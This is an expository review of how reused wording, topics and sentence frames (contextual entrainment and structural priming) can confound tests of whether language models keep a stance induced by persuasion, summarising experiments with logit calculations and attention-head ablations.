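# Lexical and structural priming as a confound in measuring whether language models keep an induced stance

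## What a stance-persistence test measures and how reused wording can imitate its result

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chat assistants run on such models, and a user can often argue one into a position it did not take at the start of the conversation. A stance-persistence test measures whether the model keeps that new position. Researchers persuade the model, let the conversation move on, and then check which side its later answers support. This matters because people consult assistants over long sessions, and an assistant whose opinions change with the latest text it was given gives unreliable advice.

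A model is also more likely to use one side's vocabulary when the conversation is already full of it. A researcher who finds that vocabulary in a later answer can mistake it for evidence that the model has kept the stance.

A *stance* is the position a model takes for or against a proposition, which researchers infer from its answers or choices. The term does not imply that the model believes things the way a person does. *Stance persistence* means that an induced stance still shows in later answers about the same proposition. *Stance transfer* means that it shows in responses to later questions or tasks that do not restate the proposition. *Priming* means that earlier text makes identical or related text more likely later, whether or not the model has adopted a stance.

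In a hypothetical conversation, a user spends ten turns arguing that cities should close their central streets to private cars. The user keeps repeating the words "reclaim" and "livable" and the sentence frame "What a city needs is ...". By the end the model agrees, which could mean that it has taken on the user's stance or only that it has picked up the user's way of talking.

### The test, step by step

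The usual procedure runs like this:

1. Before any argument, the researcher asks for the model's stance: should cities close central streets to private cars?
2. A user, often a second language model playing the part, argues for the other side.
3. The researcher may add distractor turns, unrelated exchanges that put some distance between the persuasion and the later test.
4. The researcher asks the stance question again, or sets a new task in which the stance could show.
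5. The researcher compares the answers from before and after, ideally also with answers from a conversation that contained no persuasion.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) use nearly all of these steps on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Their agent picks between two opposed statements, A and B, and then reads an argument against its choice. The researchers immediately repeat the question, insert eight unrelated question-and-answer exchanges, and ask it a final time. They count the answer sequence A–B–B as "persisted", A–B–A as "faded" and A–A–A as no change. In a further experiment on coding and web research, they compare the persuaded agent with one that has had a neutral conversation with the same turn structure.

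Their baseline figures show why step 5 matters. Without any persuasion tactic, gpt-4.1-nano gave the persisted pattern in 51.5 percent of trials, compared with 69.4 percent when the argument appealed to authority. Llama-3.1-8b gave it in 86.7 percent of trials without a tactic, more often than with any of the tactics. For that model, at least, an A–B–B sequence alone is not evidence of persuasion.

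*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where p is the probability of answer y to question x, first with no preceding text (∅) and then with the text accumulated in the conversation (c). The paper also measures behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of action implies a side. A model persuaded of veganism might pick a vegan restaurant. This behavioural measure is much closer to a test of transfer than of persistence, and its results can differ from those for stated belief. After a debate, GPT-5 shifted its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet shifted its stated belief in 24.9 percent and its behaviour in 40.0 percent. GPT-5 shifted more on both measures, but the gap between the models was 29.8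 percentage points for stated belief and only 0.6 for behaviour, so a researcher who used one measure alone would badly misjudge the gap on the other.

Researchers run a similar before-and-after test on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chat with a model that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no such chat. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. By then the participants had had a month of other conversations and presumably answered without a transcript of the chat, whereas a model in a persistence test normally has the transcript in its context.

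### The dialogue stays in view

A model's *context* is the text it reads before it writes. In an ordinary chat, the context holds the whole conversation so far, and the model's parameters do not change as the conversation goes on. Eight distractor turns after the argument about cars, the words "reclaim" and "livable" are therefore still in the context verbatim, whereas they would have faded in a listener's memory.

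Jeong and colleagues deliberately keep the same agent running so that the earlier conversation remains available during the later task. Because they don't show the agent the persuasive message again, they infer that any later influence must come from the earlier conversation and not from direct reuse of the message's wording. This inference seems premature because the earlier conversation contains that wording.

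Wording alone can change a model's answer by changing the scores it gives to possible next tokens. *Tokens* are the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, the *logit*. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit, then divides by the sum of the results over all tokens. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "Yes" and "No" have equal logits and share all the probability, each has a 50 percent chance. Adding 1 to the logit of "Yes" raises its chance to about 73 percent. If the researcher records only the most likely answer, a far smaller change is enough to flip a balanced case from one answer to the other.

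The probability of a longer passage builds up from the same steps. Researchers on priming call the earlier text, the one that exerts the influence, the *prime*, and the later text on which they measure it the *target*. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, score a target sentence by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(target | prime) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prime, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

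The prime appears in every term of the sum. Similarly, in a persistence test, the persuasive dialogue is in the context for every token of the model's answer. A token that has already occurred in the context tends to get a higher score even when it is random or irrelevant, an effect called contextual entrainment.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, guard against part of this by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question after each persuasive turn and reading its stance from the log probability of the first token. They don't rely on the model's free-text reply, because it can explicitly reject the argument while the stance shifts. They also leave these check questions and answers out of the conversation history so that they don't affect later turns. Otherwise, the final "B" in an A–B–B sequence could be partly a copy of the "B" the model wrote a few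 turns earlier. The persuasive messages stay in the history because the experiment is meant to test persuasion.

### Words, topics and frames

A model can reuse earlier text in several ways, and any of them can confound a stance test. In each pair below, the first sentence is the prime and the second is the target.

- Lexical repetition brings back a word: "We must reclaim the waterfront." / "She wants to reclaim her evenings."
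- Topical repetition brings back a subject without the words: "Cars crowd the old town." / "Why is traffic so heavy downtown?"
- Structural repetition brings back a sentence frame: "What a city needs is shade." / "What the orchestra lacks is a conductor."

None of these pairs involves a position on anything. Topical repetition is the easiest to overlook because a check for shared words will not find it. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant detail in the prompt influences what the model writes afterwards. They measured it in 13 leading models of the time.

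A follow-up, *Guilt by Association* (2026), comes closer to the problem of stance. The prompt mentions a concept, for example by saying that somebody likes koalas, and the model then writes about something that does not follow from it, such as a favourite food. The score is the percentage of outputs that are closer in meaning to the concept than the output of a control prompt without it, so chance is 50 percent. It does not measure how much closer they are, so it cannot show that the effect is large. Every model scored above 50 percent even when the prompt said that one person liked koalas and the model had to complete a sentence about another. The model had no information about the second person's tastes, so it could not have been inferring them. If mentioning a concept can affect what a model writes about a different person, a model that has read ten turns about car-free streets may well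 bring up pedestrians in a later answer without being for or against anything.

### Why psycholinguists had to rule out shared words

Early researchers on sentence priming largely argued about this same confound. *Thirty years of structural priming* (Dell and Ferreira, 2016) describes a telephone experiment that Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter published in 1982. When callers asked shopkeepers "At what time do you close?", about 60 percent included the preposition in their answer ("At five"), compared with about 40 percent when callers asked "What time do you close?" The form of the question carried over into the answers, but the experiment could not show whether shopkeepers were reusing the word "at", the pattern of a phrase that begins with a preposition, or both.

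Kathryn Bock's 1986 study was the first controlled attempt to isolate this pattern, which she called syntactic persistence. *Structural Priming* (Pickering and Ferreira, 2008) describes the experiment. Participants were told they were doing a memory task. They repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture. After the passive sentence "The referee was punched by one of the fans", they were more likely to say that the church was being struck by lightning. After the active version, "One of the fans punched the referee", they were more likely to say that lightning was striking the church. The sentence and the picture had almost no meaning in common, so participants seemed to be repeating the structure independently of the meaning.

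The sentences still shared small words such as "by", which could have explained the effect. Bock tested this in 1989 by having people repeat sentences like "the secretary was baking a cake for her boss" and then describe pictures for which the natural wording used "to", as in reading a story to a boy. If the shared word were responsible, only primes with "to" should have worked, but primes with "for" worked just as well. Bock's 1986 study had also tested an explanation based on meaning. A passive sentence puts the thing acted upon first, so speakers might have come to see that thing as important. If so, they should also have produced more sentences such as "the church is burning", but they did not.

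Word repetition and grammatical repetition are even harder to separate outside the laboratory. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) compared each turn in two large collections of everyday British conversation with the five turns before it. People who stay on a topic repeat its words, along with the grammar those words usually take. Once the researchers had accounted for word repetition, speakers reused their own sentence structures no more than chance would predict, and reused their partner's less than chance. Even turns that the researchers paired at random from different conversations shared some words and grammar, so zero overlap is the wrong baseline.

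A persuasive dialogue and a later answer will share words and frames simply because they are about the same subject. Bock had to rule out shared words as the explanation before she could claim that an abstract structure had carried over. To claim that a stance has carried over, a researcher must also rule out the shared topic and frame.

### Car-free streets, with a weak test

After the model has read the case for closing streets, a hurried researcher asks it, "Should cities reclaim their streets?" The model answers yes, and the researcher records a persistent stance.

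Most obviously, the question repeats a word that recurs throughout the dialogue. It is also slanted, because "reclaim" implies that people are taking back what was already theirs, and few would object to that. The most serious flaw is that "yes" does not commit the model to the proposition, since a motorist who wants the bus lanes removed could also say yes.

An open task does better, but only if the researcher reads the result for its position. Suppose the model has to write one line of advice for a mayor. It might write this:

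> What a city needs is a livable centre, and the quickest way to reclaim it is cheap parking that brings drivers back.

Or it might write this:

> Keep motorists out of downtown and give the asphalt to buses, bicycles and people on foot.

The advice about parking repeats the dialogue's key words and sentence frame but recommends roughly the opposite of what the user argued for. The advice about motorists plainly endorses the proposition that cities should close central streets to private cars, yet shares no content word with it. A count of shared words would wrongly rate the parking advice as closer to the user's stance, and so would a human rater or model judge who skims for familiar phrases. An output can also repeat the dialogue's wording and express its stance, as people often do when they borrow the phrases that changed their minds. Echoed wording is therefore not evidence that the stance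 is present, but it doesn't prove that the stance is absent.

Wording that a user supplies can strongly affect a model's answer to a factual question. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what a user does in a follow-up message (ask again, agree, object) from any answer the message contains. Among 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one repeat of the question, further re-asking corrected two and a fresh chat corrected none. A message that contained the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on its phrasing. When Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B models switched to the right answer, they usually copied the user's string verbatim. These were short factual questions and mostly small open models, and a name that a user supplies is information as well as wording, so the result doesn't transfer directly to attitudes. Still, a persistence test that recorded only that the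 user objected and the model changed its answer would have attributed the change to the objection instead of the supplied string.

In the car-free streets dialogue, the user could have given the same reasons for the same closure without using "reclaim", "livable" or "What a city needs is ...". The before-and-after comparison cannot show what the model would have said then. It compares a conversation that has both the argument and its wording with one that has neither, so repeating the trial would only measure their combined effect more precisely.

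## How a word in the context raises its own chance of being produced

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named contextual entrainment and measured how much a token's score rises after it appears in the context. They used factual questions, such as the colour of a mango's flesh, which give a model no side to take, so their results give a rough idea of how far wording can move a model's answers without any persuasion.

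### One short text in front of a question

The researchers started from a public collection of simple facts and turned each one into an unfinished text. After "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", for example, the correct next token is "orange". They recorded the logit of the correct token, put a short text in front of the question, and recorded it again. They did the same for a token that occurred in the added text, the *distractor*. The added text was one of four kinds:

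- Related context is a true fact of the same type: "On the inside, bananas are white." The distractor is "white".
- Irrelevant context is a true fact of another type: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." The distractor is "Ottawa".
- Random context is a single word drawn from a collection of American English texts, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual context is a false statement: "On the inside, bananas are green." The distractor is "green".

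Related, irrelevant and random context all raised the distractor's logit in GPT-2 XL and in four models from Meta's Llama family, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit rose by an average of 4.08 with related context, 4.92 with irrelevant context and 4.01 with random context. Distractors typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text multiplied that probability by 10 to 100.

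Random words remained unlikely even after a large relative increase. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a random word rose from about 0.03 percent to 0.35 percent, so the model would still hardly ever have described a mango as "Promotion". But the random words are the best evidence that the effect doesn't depend on meaning, because nothing about a mango makes "Promotion" a sensible continuation.

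Context also changed the correct answer's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant or random context lowered it by about 1.2, while related context raised it by 0.75. Niu and colleagues give an example of how related context can help. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model favoured "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about Russia's primary language.

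Counterfactual context had the strongest effect on the distractor. When the question was about Greece, "Africa" gained more from "Japan is in Africa" than "Asia" gained from "Japan is in Asia". The false statement was about a different country, so it did not contradict the correct answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning but meaning affects its size. This could matter for persuasion, where a user argues for things the model would not have said unprompted. However, they did not test opinions, and a contested opinion is different from a false fact.

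### Copying that needs a repeated token

Entrainment resembles the better-known effect of *induction heads*, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These are a type of *attention head*, a model component that passes information from earlier tokens into the calculation of the next one. Induction heads continue a pattern that has occurred before. If token B followed token A earlier in the context and A appears again, they raise the score of B, even when the text is nonsense. Once a model has read "Category 40 ids node struction", a second "Category 40 ids node" makes "struction" its top prediction.

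Induction-head copying is triggered by the repeated token A, while entrainment needs no such trigger. Suppose the user in the car-free streets dialogue keeps saying "reclaim the streets". If the model later writes "reclaim the", induction heads will raise the score of "streets". Entrainment can raise the scores of "reclaim" and "streets" anywhere in the answer, including at its first word.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes the random-word effect as consistent with induction heads. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own prompts, such as "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", where "Calculator" does not follow an earlier "is" and so there is no pattern to complete. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), which looks for entrainment in models that also process images, treats the two effects as distinct, as Niu and colleagues do.

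The effect of related context is harder to interpret because such context often repeats the wording of the question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The word "is" comes just before "Tokyo" and again at the end of the prompt, so induction heads and entrainment would both favour "Tokyo". Recording only whether "Tokyo" became more likely does not show how much each effect contributed. A persuasive dialogue followed by a question on the same subject would often have the same overlap in wording.

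### Finding the heads and switching them off

Niu and colleagues went on to look for the attention heads responsible, which they call entrainment heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Testing them one at a time could miss heads that only matter in combination, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. Instead, the researchers gave every head a switch that multiplies its output by one or zero. They then adjusted all the switches together by gradient descent, the method normally used to train a model, while leaving the model's own parameters alone. The quantity they minimised was

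L = ℓ(distractor) − ℓ(correct) + λ · (1/|H|) · Σᵢ σ(lᵢ)

where ℓ is a token's logit. The first two terms reward a large lead for the correct answer. The last term is a penalty for switching off many heads: |H| is the number of heads, lᵢ is the adjustable setting for head i, σ squeezes that setting into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers ran a separate search for each type of fact and checked the result on facts that the search had not used.

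For country capitals, they found 36 heads, or 3.5 percent of the total. Switching them off almost removed the distractor's gain:

| Average logit | No added context | With added context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor, all heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | +4.24 |
| Distractor, 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | +0.14 |
| Correct answer, all heads on | 19.51 | 20.68 | +1.17 |
| Correct answer, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 21.21 | +1.72 |

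The added text raised the distractor's average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th with all heads on, but only from 1,707th to 1,290th with the 36 heads off.

Niu and colleagues describe the added text in this test only as "distracting context". It was probably a true, related fact, because they use the same label for related context elsewhere, and related facts raised the distractor's logit by a similar amount (4.47) across all their country–capital prompts. This is not certain, because the worked example they print beside these results uses a false statement ("The capital city of Germany is Moscow").

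The number 36 is uncertain because the collection has only 24 country–capital facts, and when the researchers repeated the search five times, they found between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these runs shared 32 to 55 percent of their combined heads, compared with the 3 to 5 percent expected by chance. Switching the heads off also did more than undo the effect of the added text. It left the correct answer 13.20 logits ahead, compared with 10.76 in the unmodified model with no added text. This isn't surprising, because the search rewarded the largest possible lead, not a return to normal.

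Later work suggests that many entrainment heads are shared across types of fact, although Niu and colleagues concluded that they are specific to one type because each search found a different set. Zheng and Shi searched for heads in the same model using 19 types of fact. Switching off 80 heads found with a mixture of all types restored the correct answer's lead about as well as switching off 80 heads found for the type being tested. Switching off heads that few of the searches had found made almost no difference.

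Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion in six models. They selected the attention heads that recurred in at least half of their searches, which made up 2 to 4 percent of all heads. Switching these off roughly halved entrainment, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

Entrainment heads are unlikely to account for every effect of irrelevant text on an answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their part in another form of interference from irrelevant context, and none of its top 20 is among the 36 entrainment heads. Chance alone would give an average overlap of about 0.7 heads, so the lack of overlap is unremarkable, but the two sets are clearly different. Switching off entrainment heads to check a stance result would probably leave some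 influence of the wording in place.

### What a few logits do to the odds

The odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference between their logits. In the country–capital test with all heads on, the correct answer's logit was 10.76 higher than the distractor's without added text, which makes the odds about 47,000 to 1. With added text, the distractor's logit rose by 4.24 and the correct answer's by 1.17, so the gap fell to 7.69 and the odds to about 2,200 to 1. The distractor's odds against the correct answer improved by a factor of about 21.5.

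The correct answer nevertheless stayed in first place. A researcher who recorded only the model's top answer would have seen no effect at all.

Now suppose that a model has to choose between two answers that are exactly level, and that the wording of an earlier conversation gives one of them the same advantage of 3.07 logits. Its probability becomes

21.5 / (21.5 + 1) ≈ 0.96

The answer's probability rises from 50 percent to about 96 percent. The same logit increase would raise it from 10 percent to about 71 percent, or from 1 percent to about 18 percent. For small shifts, the change in probability per logit is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. That is 25 percentage points per logit at 50 percent, but only about 1 point at 1 percent.

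Entrainment can therefore shift answers most on evenly balanced questions, and stance questions are often fairly balanced. Researchers studying persuasion have good reason to avoid propositions on which the model almost always gives the same answer. An argument that has partly worked could also leave the model about equally likely to give either answer.

The 96 percent figure is only an illustration. It comes from applying a shift measured on factual completions in one 8-billion-parameter model to a kind of question the experiment did not include. The added text in the experiment was very short and came directly before the question, whereas the dialogue in a stance test is longer and further from the question. The question itself also tends to contain both answer options, such as "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", so both should gain from entrainment, and only the difference between their gains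 would matter.

The shift also varies a lot between models. The table below repeats the calculation for related context, averaged over all types of fact. The last row uses figures from Kukreja and colleagues, and the other rows use figures from Niu and colleagues.

| Model | Distractor's gain | Correct answer's gain | Net shift | A 50 percent option would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.08 | 0.75 | 3.33 | 97% |
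| Llama-2-13B | 3.63 | 0.84 | 2.79 | 94% |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.23 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.43 | 1.88 | 1.55 | 82% |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 3.90 | 3.34 | 0.56 | 64% |

The distractor gains about the same amount in every row, but the correct answer's gain varies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the closest of these models to a chat assistant, because its developer trained it further to follow instructions, so 82 percent is perhaps a better guide than 96. Even so, one sentence that doesn't answer the question causes a large shift.

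Zheng and Shi provide a partial check on the 3.07 figure. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that a true but irrelevant parallel fact cut the correct answer's lead by 3.86 logits on average. They averaged only the cases in which the model initially favoured the correct answer and the lead then fell by at least 0.5, which excluded about a quarter of the test cases. The average over all cases would presumably be lower. Their prompts also repeated the question's wording exactly, so induction heads may have contributed to the drop.

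### Larger models and instruction tuning

Kukreja and colleagues found that larger models showed more entrainment from a random word but less from counterfactual context. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the distractor's gain rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits with a random word and fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits with counterfactual context. They fitted both trends with a power law, E(N) = a · N^b, where E is the distractor's gain, N is the number of parameters and b is the slope of the trend. The fitted slopes imply that a model ten times as large has about 1.6 times the gain from a random word and about half the gain from counterfactual context. Pythia, a second family of models, showed the same two trends.

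Kukreja and colleagues used counterfactual statements that contradicted the answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. Niu and colleagues used counterfactual statements about something else, so the falling trend doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that false statements have a stronger effect. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from context and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that a random word makes no claim to filter out. This explanation fits the figures, but they did not test it by examining the models' internal workings.

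Liu and Chu extended the work to 26 models, including some with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They measured whole sentences instead of single tokens, comparing a sentence's average log probability per token with and without that sentence in the context. Including the sentence raised this value by an average of 2.02 across six mid-sized models, which multiplies a token's probability by about 7.5. The effect declined only slightly with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion on a set of opinion statements.

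Instruction tuning barely changed this measure. The gain was 2.11 per token in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 in the tuned version. But a true statement about something else cut the base model's accuracy from 79.4 to 44.7 percent, and the tuned model's only from 79.2 to 73.0 percent. Tuning seems to have kept the correct answer more probable than the repeated wording, even though repetition still raised that wording's probability. If so, tuning may offer less protection on an opinion question, which has no correct answer.

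No published study appears to have tested entrainment in a model that reasons at length before it answers. Liu and Chu included Qwen3 models, which can reason this way, but turned reasoning off. Reasoning could reduce entrainment by letting the model discard irrelevant material. It could also increase entrainment, because a model that restates the user's argument while reasoning puts the same words into the context again.

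### Related words and shared topics

A word can also raise the score of words related to it in meaning. Psychologists call this *semantic priming*. For example, people recognise "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor". In 2020, well before anyone had named contextual entrainment, Kanishka Misra and colleagues looked for semantic priming in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Wang (2026) reports in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* that the team found it, but that it could reverse when the rest of the sentence narrowed down what the missing word could be. A related word then became less likely.

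Wang's experiment shows how persistent these associations can be. Wang tells the model that, in this document, "doctor" means "forest", and asks for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The correct answer is "forest", while the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class". In the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the log probability of "forest" was 16.78 higher than that of "hospital" in the control prompt, but only 8.03 higher in the prompt with "doctor". The model still favoured the correct answer, but the usual meaning of "doctor" roughly halved the gap, even though "hospital" appeared in neither prompt.

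Wang found the same kind of interference in all 11 model versions tested, with average losses between 1.31 and 2.71. These losses are differences in log probability, so they convert to odds in the same way as logits. For most types of redefinition, the loss was larger when the model ordinarily associated the familiar word more strongly with the wrong answer.

Associations like these are one reason a model could mention pedestrians in an answer after the car-free streets dialogue, even if the dialogue never mentioned them.

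Words can also cue facts. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes earlier work on "context hijacking", in which researchers changed the fact a model retrieved just by putting certain words before the question. The proposed explanation is that the model's memory is associative, so each word in the prompt helps retrieve whatever usually goes with it.

The influence of a shared topic may grow with model size. Liu and Chu also scored opinion statements that were neither in the prompt nor an answer to the question. When the context contained an opinion on some other matter, these statements also became more likely, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic or style, while smaller ones depend more on its exact words. If they are right, removing repeated words from a persistence test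 would reduce the confound less in a large model than in a small one.

### An opinion on one subject and an answer on another

Liu and Chu also came closest to testing a stance. They took 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on social, political and ethical attitudes, and let six models answer each one freely. They then asked each question again after an opinion statement about a different question. For example, a statement giving a reason for not wanting immigrants as neighbours came before a question about how important family is in the respondent's life.

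The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed on the same side, averaged over the six models:

| Text placed before the question | Model had first answered in support | Model had first answered in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting statement on another question | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| Opposing statement on another question | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| The model's own first answer | 94.4% | 79.1% |

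Many of the models' answers changed sides even though nobody had tried to persuade them on the question they were answering. Whether the earlier statement was for or against something made a difference of 8.7 percentage points in both columns. Most of the switching must have another cause, because between 18 and 36 percent of answers changed sides even when the earlier statement and the model's first answer were both for or both against.

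Some of this could be an artefact of the scoring. Liu and Chu used a numerical measure of text similarity to classify each answer by whether it was closer in meaning to a prepared supporting statement or a prepared opposing one. An answer that only picked up phrasing from the earlier statement could be scored on the wrong side even though its position had not changed. The statements also came from only five survey questions, and a few unusually influential ones could have strongly affected the averages.

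## How a sentence frame makes the same frame more likely

Contextual entrainment raises the score of a token that has already occurred. A sentence frame has no token of its own, so entrainment does not obviously apply to it. "What a city needs is shade" and "What the orchestra lacks is a conductor" follow the same pattern but share only "what", "is" and "a". Researchers need two frames that can express the same content to tell whether a model repeats the pattern or just the small words that come with it.

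Most of them use the *dative alternation*, the two ways English has of describing a gift:

- The double-object frame names the recipient first: "The woman gave the man the book."
- The prepositional frame names the gift first: "The woman gave the book to the man."

Both sentences describe the same event, and apart from "to" they contain the same words in a different order. If a model favours the prepositional frame after reading a prepositional sentence about something else, neither the content nor a stance can easily explain that preference.

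### Scoring one sentence after two primes

In 2021, Sinclair and colleagues introduced a measure that later studies have taken up. They score one target sentence twice, first after a prime in the same frame and then after the same prime recast in the other frame:

priming effect = log P(target | same-frame prime) − log P(target | other-frame prime)

One of their targets is "The professor sent the tea to the band". The same-frame prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the other-frame prime is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Suppose a model gives the target a log probability of −41.0 after the first prime and −41.6 after the second. These two figures are invented, but they are about the right size, because the average sentence in the experiment had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is a log probability of −41.4. The priming effect is

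−41.0 − (−41.6) = 0.6

so the matching prime made the target e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely. The target is the same in both terms, so its own rarity cancels out. The two primes have almost the same words, so most of what those words do to the target cancels out as well.

A positive priming effect for one frame can still be misleading. If prepositional primes made every sentence about giving more likely, "The professor sent the band the tea" would also gain from the prepositional prime, and its priming effect would be negative. Sinclair and colleagues call this pattern a bias. They look for a positive effect for both frames, or at least a positive effect for one and none for the other.

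Only two of the 11 models tested, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, showed positive priming effects for both dative frames and for both active and passive sentences. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime gave the higher probability for 65.4 percent of prepositional targets and 72.1 percent of double-object targets, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect was modest, and these models were small even by the standards of the time.

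### Putting the shared words back

In that main test, a dative prime and its target shared no words, so if one used "a", the other used "the", and if one used "to", the other used "for". Sinclair and colleagues also used a published collection of word associations to exclude nouns and verbs that people associate with each other. They then built further versions of the test for GPT-2 Large, each relaxing one of these controls.

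Related words, such as "struck" in the prime and "beaten" in the target, increased the priming effect. Repeating words increased it more, and repeating a verb had a larger effect than repeating nouns. For double-object and active sentences, the biggest increase came from repeating only the function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "to"). Bock's 1989 experiment had found that priming in people did not depend on a shared preposition.

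In another test, the prime shared no words with the target sentence and was nonsensical, as in "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The priming effect in GPT-2 Large shrank for double-object and passive sentences and turned negative for prepositional and active ones. People still show priming from nonsensical sentences, so priming seems to depend more on meaning in GPT-2 Large than in people.

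Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, examined where in the target the priming effect occurs. They tested eight models, four of them tuned for chat or instructions. The priming effect compares log probabilities, which are sums over tokens, so it can also be split into one term per token.

In the example above, both targets begin with "The professor sent the", so a match between the frames can start to matter only at the fifth word, "tea" or "band". Whatever those first four words add to the priming effect for one frame, they subtract from the effect for the other. This partly explains why sentences with a large effect in one frame tended to have a small or negative effect in the other. Only 26 to 38 percent of sentences had a positive effect in both. When prime and target shared no words, the most consistent gain came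 at the sixth word, where the sentence continues with "to" in one frame and "the" in the other.

The same breakdown separates three things that a sentence-level score lumps together:

- A repeated noun gained probability itself, but the words around it did not. Both primes contain the noun, so simple entrainment should cancel out. The gain presumably depends on where in the prime the noun stood.
- A repeated preposition raised the score of that preposition. "To" occurs in the prepositional prime and is missing from the double-object prime, so entrainment on its own would favour a prepositional target. A researcher who had not controlled for it could mistake the result for priming of the frame.
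- A repeated verb affected other words too. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the models gave a higher score to a person in the next noun position, and after a prepositional prime they gave a higher score to a thing.

The last result is closest to what psycholinguists call the *lexical boost*, an increase in structural priming when prime and target share words. The other two can similarly raise the total score without making the rest of the frame more likely. In a statistical model of all the results, repeated words best predicted the size of the priming effect, and a shared preposition was also among the best predictors. Together, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation.

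### Unusual primes have larger effects

A rare frame primes people more strongly than a common one, which psycholinguists call the *inverse frequency effect*. Jumelet and colleagues found two versions of it in models. First, priming was stronger when the model gave the prime a lower probability. Second, double-object priming was stronger with verbs for which the models otherwise gave the prepositional frame a higher probability. People usually show more priming for prepositional sentences than for double objects, but the models showed the opposite, possibly because most of the verbs had this bias toward the prepositional frame.

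According to one theory of priming, people learn from prediction errors, so a more surprising sentence changes their expectations more. A model can't learn from a prime this way because its parameters stay fixed while it processes the prompt. Jumelet and colleagues suggest instead that the stronger effect of surprising sentences is present in human writing, and that models learn it in training.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the results for nonsense primes. A sentence about an iron throwing a hero to some chocolate is highly improbable, yet it had less effect than an ordinary sentence. The two studies used somewhat different measures, but the more likely explanation is that nonsense has a different effect from a sensible idea phrased unusually. A persuasive user's slogans usually phrase sensible ideas in unusual ways. If the finding extends to slogans, a striking phrase such as "reclaim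 the asphalt" would have a stronger priming effect than a plain one, but these studies didn't test slogans.

### Chat models completing sentences

These measurements use a sentence that the researcher has already written. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) instead had the models write their own. They tested early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters.

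Each model first completed a sentence whose beginning steered it towards one frame. "The racing driver gave the torn overall ..." favours a prepositional ending such as "to his mechanic", while "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic ..." favours a double object, with an ending such as "a wrench". The model then completed "The patient showed ...", which allows either frame. ChatGPT used the prepositional frame in 71 percent of its completions after using that frame, and in 58 percent after using a double object. For Vicuna, the figures were 81 and 51 percent. In both models the difference was larger when the two sentences had the same verb, an effect called the lexical boost.

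The model wrote part of the prime in this experiment. In a persistence test, the model also writes roughly half of the conversation, so its own replies could prime it if they used the user's sentence frames. However, Cai and colleagues did not separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the word "to". A prepositional prime such as "gave the torn overall to his mechanic" already contains "to", and some of the 13-point difference in ChatGPT could come from that one word. The experiment also had no condition without a prime.

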